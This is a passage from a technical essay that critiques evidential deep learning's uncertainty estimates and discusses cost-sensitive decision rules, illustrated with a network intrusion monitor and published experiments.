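The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which never happens in practice. A real network shares its weights across all inputs and its training stops at some point, so its evidence stays finite. But the architecture and the training schedule determine the amount of evidence, and neither has any obvious connection to the network's epistemic uncertainty.

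### The penalty decides where the evidence stops

The penalty, whose weight $\lambda$ the designer chooses, is what keeps evidence from growing without limit. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, by Shen, Ryu and colleagues, works out where it stops. They show that several methods with different motivations, including one version of Prior Networks, train towards the same kind of target. For losses based on the logarithm, with a flat starting distribution, the target has a simple formula:

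$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{q_k}{\lambda}$$

Since the class probabilities sum to one, $S$ is $K + 1/\lambda$. For the connections above, the formula gives these values:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Dirichlet parameters | $S$ | Vacuity | Mean probability of intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8, 1.1, 1.1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 9, 2, 2 | 13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 81, 11, 11 | 103 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

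Changing $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 turns something much like alert A into something much like alert B, without any change in the data. Every familiar input also ends up with the same vacuity, whether the training set contained five examples like it or a million. A large $\lambda$ also pulls the network's mean probability of intrusion towards one third, although the true chance is 0.10 in every row.

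The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum, so Shen and colleagues also trained networks on samples of increasing size. They measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is the entropy of the mean probabilities minus the average entropy over the Dirichlet distribution. This measure stayed almost constant as the sample grew, although accuracy on test data kept improving. Their measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a fixed property of the data, changed with $\lambda$.

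This theorem does not directly cover the original EDL loss. Shen and colleagues analyse a squared-error loss whose penalty covers all the evidence, and they show that it too has a fixed target, though without a simple formula. The 2018 penalty leaves out the true class's evidence, which changes the target but doesn't make it depend on the sample size. For the same connections, the 2018 loss at full penalty weight is lowest with about 2.1 units of evidence for benign and none for the other classes, which gives a vacuity of about 0.58. If every connection with those measurements were benign, the loss would keep falling as evidence for benign grew, and vacuity would approach zero.

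So under the original loss, vacuity on familiar inputs depends mainly on how much the classes overlap. That overlap is aleatoric uncertainty, which vacuity was supposed to exclude.

An experiment with ambiguous digits fits this result. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2025) trained a standard EDL network on clean handwritten digits mixed with ambiguous ones, such as a shape between 7 and 9, and also tested it on pictures of clothing. Epistemic uncertainty for the ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with that for the clothing, although the network had trained on ambiguous digits but not on clothing. Some clean digits got high values too. Yoon and Kim consider it ideal for ambiguous digits to fall between clean digits and clothing. By the strict definition of epistemic uncertainty, ambiguous digits should score about as low as clean ones, since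 more examples would not make them less ambiguous.

### What happens if the penalty shrinks with the data

Bengs and colleagues also analyzed losses with a penalty. They claimed that if $\lambda$ is too large, uncertainty remains even with unlimited data, and that if $\lambda$ is too small, all uncertainty disappears at any sample size. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as zero, when for a continuous distribution it is minus infinity. Correcting this mistake invalidates the claim about small $\lambda$ and strengthens the claim about large $\lambda$, because some uncertainty remains for every positive $\lambda$. The result about losses without a penalty is unaffected.

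In simulations of a fair coin by Bengs and colleagues, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the average entropy of the best-scoring prediction fell from 7.4 after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000, on a scale where a flat distribution scores about 10. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, so this result seems at first to favor EDL and contradict the theorem.

The likely explanation is that the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole data set, as Bayesian statistics counts a prior. The result would then depend only on the number of tosses divided by $\lambda$, as it seems to. A weight of 0.1 with 1,000 tosses gave an entropy of 4.869, and a weight of 10 with 100,000 tosses gave 4.870. EDL adds the penalty again for every training example, so more data does not reduce its influence. Bengs and colleagues themselves point to this as the difference from Bayesian learning.

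A possible repair is to make $\lambda$ smaller as the data grows. If $\lambda = 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tosses, the target becomes $\alpha_k = 1 + Nq_k$, which in the coin example is exactly what Bayes' rule gives with a flat prior. Bengs and colleagues discuss a decreasing $\lambda$ but object that someone outside the learner is still setting the uncertainty.

A more practical problem for a classifier is that one value of $N$ would apply to every input, so a type of device that appears five times in a million recorded connections would get a million units of evidence. The right $N$ for an input is the number of training examples relevant to it, which the loss does not contain.

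Posterior Networks, a family of methods related to EDL, estimate how densely the training data of each class surrounds an input and multiply that density by the number of examples in the class. The result is much closer to an actual count of nearby training examples, but it is only as accurate as the density estimate. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage on real images and report that these methods may perform poorly even when the inputs have only a moderate number of dimensions.

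### Labels cannot tell the two alerts apart

In a 2023 follow-up that Shen and colleagues review, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman examined whether a better loss could be found. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score. Cross-entropy, for example, is proper for ordinary class probabilities. They argue that virtually no scoring rule is proper for distributions over class probabilities when the score depends on observed labels.

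Alerts A and B show why. If we draw a set of class probabilities from alert A's Dirichlet distribution and then draw one label from those probabilities, the label is benign 80% of the time, because each label's probability depends only on the distribution's mean. Alert B's distribution gives the same result. Since the two distributions produce labels in identical proportions, no score computed from one label at a time can favour A's distribution when it is correct and B's when B's is correct.

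Some losses are applied to the mean prediction instead of averaged over the distribution. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) studies these losses, which are common in evidential regression. Shen and colleagues report its finding that the best distribution is not unique. Some evidential classifiers also use such a loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's mean probability. If the connection is benign, this loss is 0.22 for both alerts A and B, so without a penalty the training objective does not favor either one.

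In the same paper, Jürgens and colleagues propose comparing EDL against a reference distribution. This is the distribution of class probabilities that ordinary classifiers would give for one input if each were trained on a new training set of the same size from the same source. If ten monitors, each trained on a different month of traffic, all give a connection a 10% chance of being an intrusion, epistemic uncertainty about it is low. It is high if their estimates range from 1% to 60%.

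They prove that minimizing a loss averaged over the distribution, with no penalty, reduces the distribution to a single point. They also prove that for any source of data, there is some penalty weight $\lambda$ at which the learned distribution differs from the reference. The second result is weak because a designer could avoid that value of $\lambda$. The formula from Shen and colleagues mostly makes up for this weakness by showing that the training target does not depend on the sample size, whereas the spread between retrained classifiers does.

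Defenders of EDL can fairly reply that no one has to accept this reference. Bengs and colleagues themselves say that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth, since it depends on the learner's assumptions as well as the data. A Bayesian would use a posterior distribution instead of repeated training sets, but a posterior also narrows as relevant data accumulates. It is hard to think of a reasonable standard by which epistemic uncertainty about a familiar input would stay the same after a thousand times more data.

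Shen and colleagues point out that the impossibility argument applies only to learning from labels. A network can learn to match a whole distribution if something else supplies one. Their method, Bootstrap Distillation, trains several classifiers on different random subsets of the data and then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. It did best or nearly best among the methods they compared, both at detecting unfamiliar images and at detecting its own mistakes, with the clearest gains on CIFAR100. Its epistemic uncertainty also behaved as the definition requires. Only one network has to run once the system is in use, but the extra classifiers must be trained first, and EDL's main attraction was that it avoided this extra training.

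### Unfamiliar inputs

These arguments concern familiar inputs, but people mostly want vacuity to detect unfamiliar ones, so the arguments don't prove that vacuity is useless. Shen and colleagues offer an explanation for EDL's good results on unfamiliar inputs that has little to do with what the model knows. Engineers could already detect out-of-distribution inputs by their energy, $-\log \sum_k e^{u_k}$, where the $u_k$ are the network's raw scores. Training lowers energy on familiar inputs and can also raise it on examples of unfamiliar ones.

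If evidence is the exponential of the score, the sum in this formula is the total evidence, so ordering inputs by vacuity is the same as ordering them by energy. On this reading, EDL keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards, and the Dirichlet distribution is a convenient way to represent it. Shen and colleagues tested four values of $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1 on CIFAR10, and smaller values gave better detection. Tuning the system for detection therefore pushes the total evidence on familiar inputs very high, which makes it even harder to interpret as a count.

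Standard EDL's loss does not force evidence to be low on unfamiliar inputs. It may be low anyway, and experiments by Tang and colleagues show how much this depends on the data. They trained one classifier on CIFAR10 and another on photographs of blood cells. They tested the CIFAR10 classifier on unfamiliar images of house numbers, flowers and CIFAR100, and the blood-cell classifier on colon tissue, kidney cells and scans of abdominal organs. They measured how often a randomly picked unfamiliar image got a higher uncertainty than a randomly picked familiar one. Guessing would score 50%.

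| Method | Trained on CIFAR10 | Trained on blood cells |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.2 | 43.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| Standard EDL | 81.7 | 29.9 |
| Natural Posterior Network (density-based) | 85.4 | 64.8 |
| Re-EDL | 88.3 | 56.6 |
| Flexible EDL | 85.6 | 49.0 |
| Variational EDL | 89.7 | 75.3 |

On CIFAR10, standard EDL does slightly better than softmax and worse than the ensemble. On blood cells, it does far worse than guessing. Its score for the organ scans was 15.3, meaning that roughly 85% of the time the network was less uncertain about an organ scan than about a blood cell, so a policy that sent high-vacuity cases to a human would have sent the wrong ones.

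Tang and colleagues suspect that medical images produce unusually large internal activations, and that the last layer converts their size into evidence. They support this with activations from a few sample images, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. If they are right, an extreme connection could also produce large activations in the monitor and so receive more evidence, which an attacker could exploit.

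These comparisons need some caution because better-trained baselines might have closed some of the gap. Tang and colleagues trained for at most 30 epochs, and their softmax network reached only 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR10, while the public network that Sensoy and colleagues converted started at 95.2%. Tang and colleagues also report CIFAR10 averages of 91.3 for variational EDL and 89.6 for Re-EDL, but their individual results average 89.7 and 88.3, which are the values in the table above.

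### What the later versions repair

Re-EDL, from 2025, removes the variance term from the loss. The remaining squared error depends only on the mean prediction, so more evidence no longer lowers it, as it did in the 0.371 and 0.343 calculation. Less evidence doesn't lower it either, so the loss still doesn't train the model to report less evidence when it knows less.

Variational EDL is the repaired version proposed by Tang and colleagues. It treats the class probabilities as a hidden quantity with a flat prior and derives the loss from a standard approximation to Bayesian inference. The practical change is that the penalty also covers evidence for the true class. A new last layer also caps the evidence. It learns a typical direction $r_k$ for each class in the network's internal representation $\hat{x}$ and computes

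$$e_k = \mathrm{softplus}\big(\gamma\,(\cos(\hat{x}, r_k) - m)\big)$$

where training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the margin $m$. With a scale of 10 and a margin of 0.5, an input that points exactly in a class's direction gets about 5 units of evidence, and one at right angles to it gets about 0.007. Only direction counts, so multiplying the representation by a thousand changes nothing. This deals with the large activations directly. It doesn't help with an unfamiliar input that happens to point the same way as a known class, as an attack that imitates ordinary traffic might.

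The penalty and the new layer both seem to matter. With neither, the network scored 33.3 at telling house numbers from CIFAR10 images. The penalty alone raised this to 82.5, the new layer alone to 81.5, and the two together to 93.6. On blood cells, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepted 37% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 97% for standard EDL.

The theoretical objection still applies, though. The loss has the same form as the squared-error loss that Shen and colleagues analysed, so its target should depend on the penalty weight and not on the amount of data. The claimed proof that adding exactly one to each class's evidence is optimal is also weaker than it seems. Tang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error on new data that gets lower as the added constants get smaller, but they require each constant to be at least one, so one is the best value only because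 it is the smallest they allow.

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, address a different fault, in which an evidential network stops learning from an example as the example's evidence approaches zero. They prove that this happens with softplus and exponential activations as well as with ReLU. They report that an evidential network with ReLU reached about 36% accuracy on CIFAR100, nearly 40 points below softmax.

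Each correction to the network is scaled by the slope of the function that turns scores into evidence, and that slope approaches zero as the evidence does. At 0.01 units of evidence, the slope is about 0.01 for both softplus and the exponential. At one unit, it is 0.63 for softplus and 1 for the exponential, which may partly explain why the exponential trains better. The KL penalty makes this worse, because an example that the network once got wrong may lose its evidence and never regain it.

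Pandey and colleagues add a term that raises evidence for the correct class on such examples. If a familiar input can have high vacuity because training stalled on it, high vacuity doesn't show that the input is unfamiliar, and more data of the same kind might not lower it. But Pandey and colleagues describe their work as separate from the question of whether evidential uncertainty is reliable, and the new term doesn't tie evidence to the number of relevant examples. Starting from a trained softmax network may avoid much of the stalling, since the CIFAR100 network that Sensoy and colleagues converted lost little accuracy.

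Yoon and Kim's Flexible EDL replaces the single Dirichlet distribution with a mixture of $K$ Dirichlet distributions. Besides the parameters $\alpha$, the network outputs a set of class weights $w$ and a number $\tau$. The $k$-th distribution in the mixture has weight $w_k$ and parameters $\alpha$ with $\tau$ added to the $k$-th. Suppose that for a scan of the company's machines, the network outputs $\alpha = (1,1,1)$, $\tau = 17$ and weights of one half each for benign and probe. The result is an even mixture of Dirichlet distributions with parameters (18, 1, 1) and (1, 18, 1), which has one peak near certainty of benign and another near certainty of probe. An ordinary Dirichlet distribution would have to put a single peak between them.

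Two peaks are correct if the measurements determine whether the scan is benign but the network hasn't learned which ones to use. If half of all such scans are benign and the measurements can't distinguish them from the rest, a single sharp peak at one half would be correct, and two peaks would present aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method does not fully separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

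Flexible EDL reached 69.4% accuracy on CIFAR100, against 45.9% for standard EDL. On a version of CIFAR10 with very unequal class sizes, which is closer to network traffic, it reached 63.7% against 42.6%. Detection of unfamiliar images improved in every comparison, and each prediction took only 1.3% longer. In the separate blood-cell test by Tang and colleagues, however, flexible EDL did no better than guessing.

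Yoon and Kim also name the critics and respond to them. They repeated the sample-size experiment with 500 to 50,000 CIFAR10 images. The epistemic uncertainty of flexible EDL fell steadily as the training set grew, while that of standard EDL followed no consistent trend. This is the best evidence so far that an evidential network trained only on labels can behave as the definition requires.

The loss gives no reason for this decline in uncertainty. It consists of the squared error averaged over the new distribution plus a term that involves only the weights $w$. Bengs and colleagues prove that the averaged squared error is lowest when the distribution shrinks to a point. The extra term does not prevent this, because $\alpha$ can grow without limit while $w$ stays at its best value. Anything that brings training closer to the minimum, possibly including more data, would therefore lower the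 uncertainty. Yoon and Kim concede that their method still relies on outside regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty, such as limiting the size of the network's outputs. The decline may well be real and useful, but no one has shown that it happens at the right rate.

### Ranking cases and putting a number on them

The strongest defence of vacuity is that many uses need only a ranking. If the analyst has time for 50 connections a day, the monitor can send the 50 with the highest vacuity, whether the top value is 0.3 or 0.9. Shen and colleagues accept this use despite their criticism, and describe EDL as an efficient way to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Given the blood-cell results, designers should not assume that the ranking will hold on a new kind of data. But if they have labelled connections that include unfamiliar traffic, they can easily check whether that traffic and the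 model's mistakes rank near the top.

The scale of the evidence matters when the network's output is multiplied by a cost. Suppose a different training setting, with the same data, halves all the network's evidence. Alert A still ranks as better understood than alert B. But for the same connection, B's vacuity rises from 0.30 to 0.46 and its mean probability of intrusion from 0.10 to 0.15, so the expected loss from admitting an intrusion goes up by half.

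Differences this large occur in practice. Tang and colleagues ran three evidential methods on photographs of roads, some with artificial rain or fog. All three gave higher average uncertainty for the altered images, but their averages for the ordinary images were 0.23, 0.25 and 0.41. Designers could base a warning threshold on any of the three methods, provided they set it separately for each. At most one of these averages can be the actual share of knowledge that the network lacks, and there is no way to tell which.

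To turn a rank into a usable number, the designers would have to measure error rates. They could group the connections in a calibration set (labelled cases kept out of training) by vacuity and count how often the monitor was wrong in each group. If 4% of its decisions were wrong where vacuity lay between 0.2 and 0.3, they could multiply that 4% by a cost. The error rate comes from the labels, and vacuity is used only to form the groups. The rate holds only for traffic like that in the calibration set, so it is least reliable for the unfamiliar connections that vacuity was meant to catch.

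## Severity and expected cost

To turn an error rate into an expected cost, someone must first decide how bad each kind of error is. Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers both call the result "risk", but they mean different things by the word.

### What "risk" means

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. The wording dates back at least to the guide's 1999 edition, the source for the entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, an official engineering vocabulary. The EU's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*).

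The "combination" of probability and severity does not have to be a product. ISO/IEC ask for a statement of what is acceptable for both components, and two separate limits would satisfy that. The probability component is broader than a class probability because it covers exposure to the hazard, the hazardous event itself, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. If the company's other defences usually stop an intrusion within minutes, that intrusion is less of a risk than one nobody would notice, even if the monitor gives both the same probability. The company can allow for this in the probability or the severity, but shouldn't do so in both.

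In machine learning, risk usually means average loss:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(h(X), Y)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $X$ an input, $Y$ its true class and $L$ the loss. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that $L$ is normally an abstract measure of prediction error, such as a squared difference, rather than a measure of lost lives or quality of life. $R$ also averages the loss over all inputs, so it describes the classifier as a whole and can't determine whether to allow a particular connection. The monitor's decision requires the expected cost of each action given that connection's class probabilities.

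### Harms that an average hides

Varshney defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events, and counts an outcome as harmful only if its cost exceeds a threshold. He uses "risk" for cases where the probabilities of the outcomes are known, so that one can calculate an expected cost, and "uncertainty" for cases where they are unknown or only partly known. Training a classifier to minimise average loss addresses only the risk.

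Training data that comes from the wrong source, or lacks rare kinds of input, can therefore lead to serious harm that barely changes the average cost. Suppose one connection in 10,000 is a new kind of intrusion, the monitor allows all of them, and each costs 20 units. This adds only 0.002 units to the average cost per connection, but it means 100 break-ins per million connections.

Averages are also less informative when there are few cases. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, note that a system in use handles a finite number of cases, so its actual losses can be much higher than expected even with the best possible classifier. If the monitor allows ten unrelated connections, each with a 10% chance of being an intrusion, the expected number of intrusions is one, but there is a 7% chance of three or more.

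Varshney separates applications such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, where errors do real harm and the data may not be representative, from applications such as choosing the top story on a web portal, where errors do little harm and data is plentiful. He thinks minimising average loss is enough for the second group. The monitor doesn't quite fit either group, because it makes an enormous number of decisions, most of them trivial but a few very important. Average loss is probably a good guide to how much work the monitor will disrupt by blocking harmless traffic, but not to how much damage intruders will do.

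### The monitor's cost table

Suppose the company settles on these severities, in arbitrary units:

| Action | Benign | Probe | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Block | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking a benign connection interrupts someone's work, which costs 5. Allowing a probe gives away a little information, and allowing an intrusion is four times as bad as a wrongful block. If $c_{a,k}$ is the severity of action $a$ when the true class is $k$, the expected cost of the action is

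$$C(a) = \sum_{k} \hat{p}_k \, c_{a,k}$$

Alerts A and B both have mean probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Allowing either one therefore has an expected cost of $0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 20 = 2.2$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $0.8 \times 5 = 4.0$, so the monitor should allow both. The expected costs are the same for both alerts, although A has 97 units of evidence and B only seven, because the formula uses the mean probabilities and not the amount of evidence. Distinguishing the alerts requires a measure that also depends on the amount of evidence, such as an upper limit on the cost.

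Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule of taking the action with the least expected cost. If a connection can only be benign or an intrusion, blocking has the lower expected cost under the monitor's table whenever the chance of intrusion exceeds 20%. The monitor will therefore block some connections that are probably harmless.

Severities can also vary from case to case, as they do between a lobby printer and a payroll database. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to refuse a credit card transaction of $x$ dollars. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in customer annoyance. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs $x$, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of $x$. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 transaction if the chance of fraud is above about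 40%, and a $1,000 transaction if it is above about 4%.

A cost table can contain a less obvious mistake. Elkan criticises one published with a well-known collection of German loan applications:

| Action | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Grant the loan | 5 | 0 |

Refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The 1 in the table is a missed profit, while the 5 is money lost, so the two entries have different baselines. A consistent table would have zeros for refusing a loan and a gain of 1 for granting one to someone who repays. Elkan prefers to count benefits relative to the position before the decision because this makes the mistake harder to make.

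Correcting the mistake changes the expected costs but not which action is best, because it subtracts the same amount from both entries in a column. If the company counted a completed benign connection as a gain of 5 and a blocked one as zero, the expected cost of allowing alert A would be −1.8 instead of 2.2, and that of blocking it would be 0 instead of 4.0. Allowing is still better by 1.8. But a policy such as "the monitor may act alone if the expected cost is below 3" would let through connections that it used to stop. The company therefore has to decide which outcome counts as zero before it chooses a limit.

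The scale of the evidence also affects the expected costs. If a different training setting halved the evidence, the expected cost would be 3.4 for allowing alert B and 3.5 for blocking it, so the decision would nearly reverse.

### Training with costs, or deciding with them

Cost-sensitive learning covers methods that account for unequal costs. Engineers can build the costs into a particular kind of model, change the training data or the loss, or leave training unchanged and apply the costs to the trained model's probabilities.

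The usual way to change the training data is to alter the proportions of the classes. Elkan proves how much to alter them when there are two classes. To lower a classifier's decision threshold from a probability of 50% to 20%, as the monitor's costs require, one should keep only a quarter of the benign examples. But he advises against this for the methods he studied, because changing the proportions had little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He recommends training on the data as it is and then calculating which action has the lowest expected cost.

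Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion about neural networks in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*. They based severity on a hierarchy of classes, so that mistaking a car for a bus is a smaller error than mistaking it for a lamppost. On two large image collections, they found that two of the existing training methods designed to make errors milder mostly added mild errors and left the severe ones in place. An ordinary network with the least-expected-cost rule applied after training ranked the possible answers better than those methods did, and it lost very little accuracy.

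Most of that gain was in the alternatives ranked below the top answer. Karthik and colleagues prove that, when the costs come from a tree, the rule never changes a top answer whose probability is above one half, and networks often give their top answer a higher probability than that. The proof requires symmetric costs, and the monitor's costs are not symmetric. For a connection that is 79% likely to be benign and 21% likely to be an intrusion, the expected cost is 4.2 for allowing it and 3.95 for blocking it.

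### A prior that depends on cost

Risk-aware EDL builds costs into an evidential classifier. Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues outlined the idea in *Not all Mistakes are Equal* (2020) and presented a working method in *Misclassification Risk and Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Classifiers* (2021). The 2024 paper on risk-aware classification extended the method to three ways of training.

The method relies on pignistic probabilities, a term that comes from the Latin word for a bet. They are the probabilities with which a rational decision-maker would choose each option when forced to choose. Standard EDL adds one to the evidence for each class. Risk-aware EDL replaces these ones with numbers $\gamma_k$ that depend on the input $x$:

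$$\alpha_k = e_k + \gamma_k(x), \qquad \gamma(x) = K \, \mathrm{softmax}\big(W g(x) + d\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the internal representation passed to the network's last layer, and $W$ and $d$ are additional trainable parameters. Because softmax outputs sum to one, the prior counts still sum to $K$, and only their division among the classes changes. With softmax outputs of 0.033, 0.3 and 0.667, the three prior counts are about 0.1, 0.9 and 2. Training shifts the counts towards classes that would do little harm if predicted wrongly. In subjective logic, this means the network learns a base rate of $\gamma_k / K$ for each class, and the weight of these base rates in the final probabilities equals the vacuity.

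Suppose the monitor has learned prior counts of 0.3, 0.3 and 2.4, because mistaking something else for an intrusion is a relatively minor error. The probability of intrusion rises from 0.10 to 0.11 for alert A and to 0.24 for alert B, but both are still labeled benign. A third connection has two units of evidence for benign and none for the other classes. Its probabilities are 0.46 for benign, 0.06 for the second class and 0.48 for intrusion, so the classifier now labels it an intrusion.

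The prior counts total three, so they can overturn the leading class only if its lead is smaller than three units of evidence. Sensoy and colleagues intend this, because they want the classifier to choose the most likely class when it is confident and to avoid dangerous choices when it isn't. But costs also matter when evidence is plentiful and the classes overlap. Suppose a connection has evidence of 69 for benign, none for probe and 28 for intrusion. With the standard prior, its chance of intrusion is 29%, so allowing it has an expected cost of 5.8 and blocking it 3.5. The learned prior cannot overcome a lead of 41, so the classifier will still call the connection benign. Sensoy and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may not take cost into account when it makes a wrong prediction with very low uncertainty.

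Costs can also be counted twice by mistake. In the older literature on belief functions, a pignistic probability normally comes from sharing uncommitted mass equally, and costs enter only when one compares actions. The probabilities in risk-aware EDL already include the costs, so they are no longer forecasts. If the company applied its cost table to alert B's adjusted probabilities, the expected cost would be 4.9 for allowing and 3.7 for blocking, so the monitor would block a connection that it should allow on the original probabilities. Such a classifier should either choose its most probable class or keep the unadjusted probabilities for calculating expected costs.

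### Three ways to train the prior

For a training example of class $y$, let $R_{yi}$ be the cost of labelling it as class $i$. The expected cost under the adjusted probabilities is

$$\frac{\sum_i R_{yi}\,(e_i + \gamma_i)}{K + \sum_j e_j}$$

The riskEDL variant adds this cost, without its denominator, to the usual EDL loss and trains the entire network at once. Keeping the denominator would reward the network for producing unsupported evidence. Suppose the network can't recognise an intrusion and starts with no evidence and a flat prior. If labelling the intrusion benign costs 20 and labelling it a probe costs 1, the expected cost is $21/3 = 7$. Adding ten units of unsupported evidence for probe lowers the expected cost to $31/13 \approx 2.4$. Without the denominator, the same addition raises the penalty from 21 to 31.

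In EDL(p), engineers first train an ordinary evidential network and freeze it. They then train only $W$ and $d$ to minimise the full expected cost, including its denominator. Because the evidence is fixed, this second step can't lower the cost by fabricating evidence, and it can't damage the network's uncertainty estimates. For the digit classifier in the experiments, it trains only about 5,000 parameters.

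The remaining variant, EDL(pg), is for cases where nobody can write down the cost table. It also starts from a frozen network. For each training example, it samples a class from its current probabilities, receives the cost of that choice, and adjusts the prior to make high-cost choices less likely. This might suit a company, since it is often easier to see what a mistake cost than to list all the possible costs in advance. But if a monitor blocks a connection, it may never become clear whether the connection was an intrusion, so the cost of blocking it would be unknown. The experiments avoided this difficulty because every training image had a label.

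### What the experiments measured

Sensoy and colleagues tested the three variants on MNIST digits and CIFAR10 photographs, training versions of the LeNet network for 50 epochs. Reading a digit too high costs the square of the difference, and reading it too low costs the difference, so reading a 4 as a 9 costs 25 and reading a 9 as a 4 costs 5. For photographs, confusing two animals or two vehicles costs 1, mistaking an animal for a vehicle costs 10, and mistaking a vehicle for an animal costs 50.

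| Method | MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST cost | CIFAR10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.4 | 9.23 | 72.1 | 11.39 |
| Cost-sensitive training | 99.35 | 7.47 | 72.3 | 4.92 |
| Standard EDL | 99.3 | 7.91 | 72.8 | 10.37 |
| riskEDL | 99.3 | 3.37 | 73.0 | 3.07 |
| EDL(p) | 99.32 | 2.92 | 72.4 | 2.58 |
| EDL(pg) | 99.28 | 3.02 | 73.6 | 2.85 |

EDL(p) has the lowest cost on both datasets, 61% below cost-sensitive training on MNIST and 48% below it on CIFAR10, with almost the same accuracy. EDL(pg) comes close without access to the full cost table, and it outperforms cost-sensitive training within a few epochs.

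Sensoy and colleagues call these figures average misclassification costs for the test set, but the MNIST figures cannot be averages over all the test images. The largest possible cost is 81, for reading a 0 as a 9. Cross-entropy got 0.6% of the images wrong, so its average cost over all the images could be at most 0.49, but the reported figure is 9.23. The figures are probably averages over the misclassified images only. *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation (2022)* also uses MNIST and CIFAR10 but divides the total cost by the total number of test images, so its costs are not comparable with these.

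The average cost per error can be misleading, as Karthik and colleagues show for the earlier methods. A monitor that wrongly allows ten intrusions has an average cost of 20 per error. If it also wrongly allows ten probes, its average falls to 11, although its total cost rises from 200 to 220. This doesn't seem to have happened here, because the accuracies are nearly equal. If the MNIST costs are per error, the total for the 10,000 test images was about 550 with cross-entropy, 490 with cost-sensitive training and 200 with EDL(p).

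EDL(p) keeps the network frozen and retrains only the prior. With MNIST's ten classes, the prior can change a prediction only if the leading class is ahead by less than ten units of evidence. Retraining it cut the cost of errors by almost two thirds, so most of standard EDL's high-cost errors on familiar digits must have had small leads. The experiment did not include unfamiliar inputs, for which the leads could be different.

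A more serious gap is that Sensoy and colleagues do not describe any of their three baselines as choosing the label with the least expected cost. The cross-entropy and standard EDL networks did not use the cost table, and cost-sensitive training used it only as an extra penalty in the loss. The 2021 experiments used the same kinds of baseline. The least-expected-cost rule needs no training, and Elkan had recommended it two decades earlier. Some of the improvement may come from letting costs influence uncertain predictions, which the rule also does.

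The rule might not perform best, though. Suppose a network gives an image a 60% chance of being a 9 and a 40% chance of being a 4. The expected cost is 10 for labelling it 9 and 3 for labelling it 4. The label with the lowest expected cost is 5, at 2.8, even though 5 has zero probability of being correct. The rule would therefore sacrifice accuracy that the risk-aware variants kept. It would also fail when the network is confident but wrong. A fair comparison would apply the rule to both the softmax and standard EDL probabilities and measure the cost over all the test images.

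In 2021, Sensoy and colleagues also reported a lower cost for their method than for cost-sensitive training, at 3.44 against 5.9 on MNIST and 3.54 against 4.7 on CIFAR10. Entropy separated right from wrong answers somewhat better after the cost training, with a CIFAR10 score of 0.85 against 0.81 for standard EDL, where guessing scores 0.5. But the cross-entropy network's cost on CIFAR10 was 5.8 in 2021 and 11.39 in 2024, with the same cost table and similar accuracy. Neither set of results includes a range over repeated runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

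### Who decides how bad an error is?

Researchers invented the costs in these experiments. In a real system, someone must be responsible for the cost table, and people affected by the same decision may want different numbers in it. In Varshney's example of a loan, the applicant wants approval in any case, the lender wants to approve only people who will probably repay, and society wants the lender not to discriminate. The usual loss function represents the lender's view. For the monitor, the security team will want a high cost for intrusions, while employees who lose their connections will want a high cost for wrongful blocks.

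ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level of risk accepted in a given context based on "the current values of society". These values are not very consistent. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aircraft.

A classifier without a cost table also makes a judgement about severity, because choosing the most probable class treats all errors as equally bad. Almost nobody believes this about intrusions. A written table at least gives people specific values to dispute, and they may not need to agree on them exactly. For alerts A and B, allowing is the better choice as long as the cost assigned to an intrusion is below 38, so a security team that sets it at 15 and a manager who sets it at 30 would make the same choice. The exact values matter more when there is a limit on expected cost, because every change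 in severity changes the expected cost.

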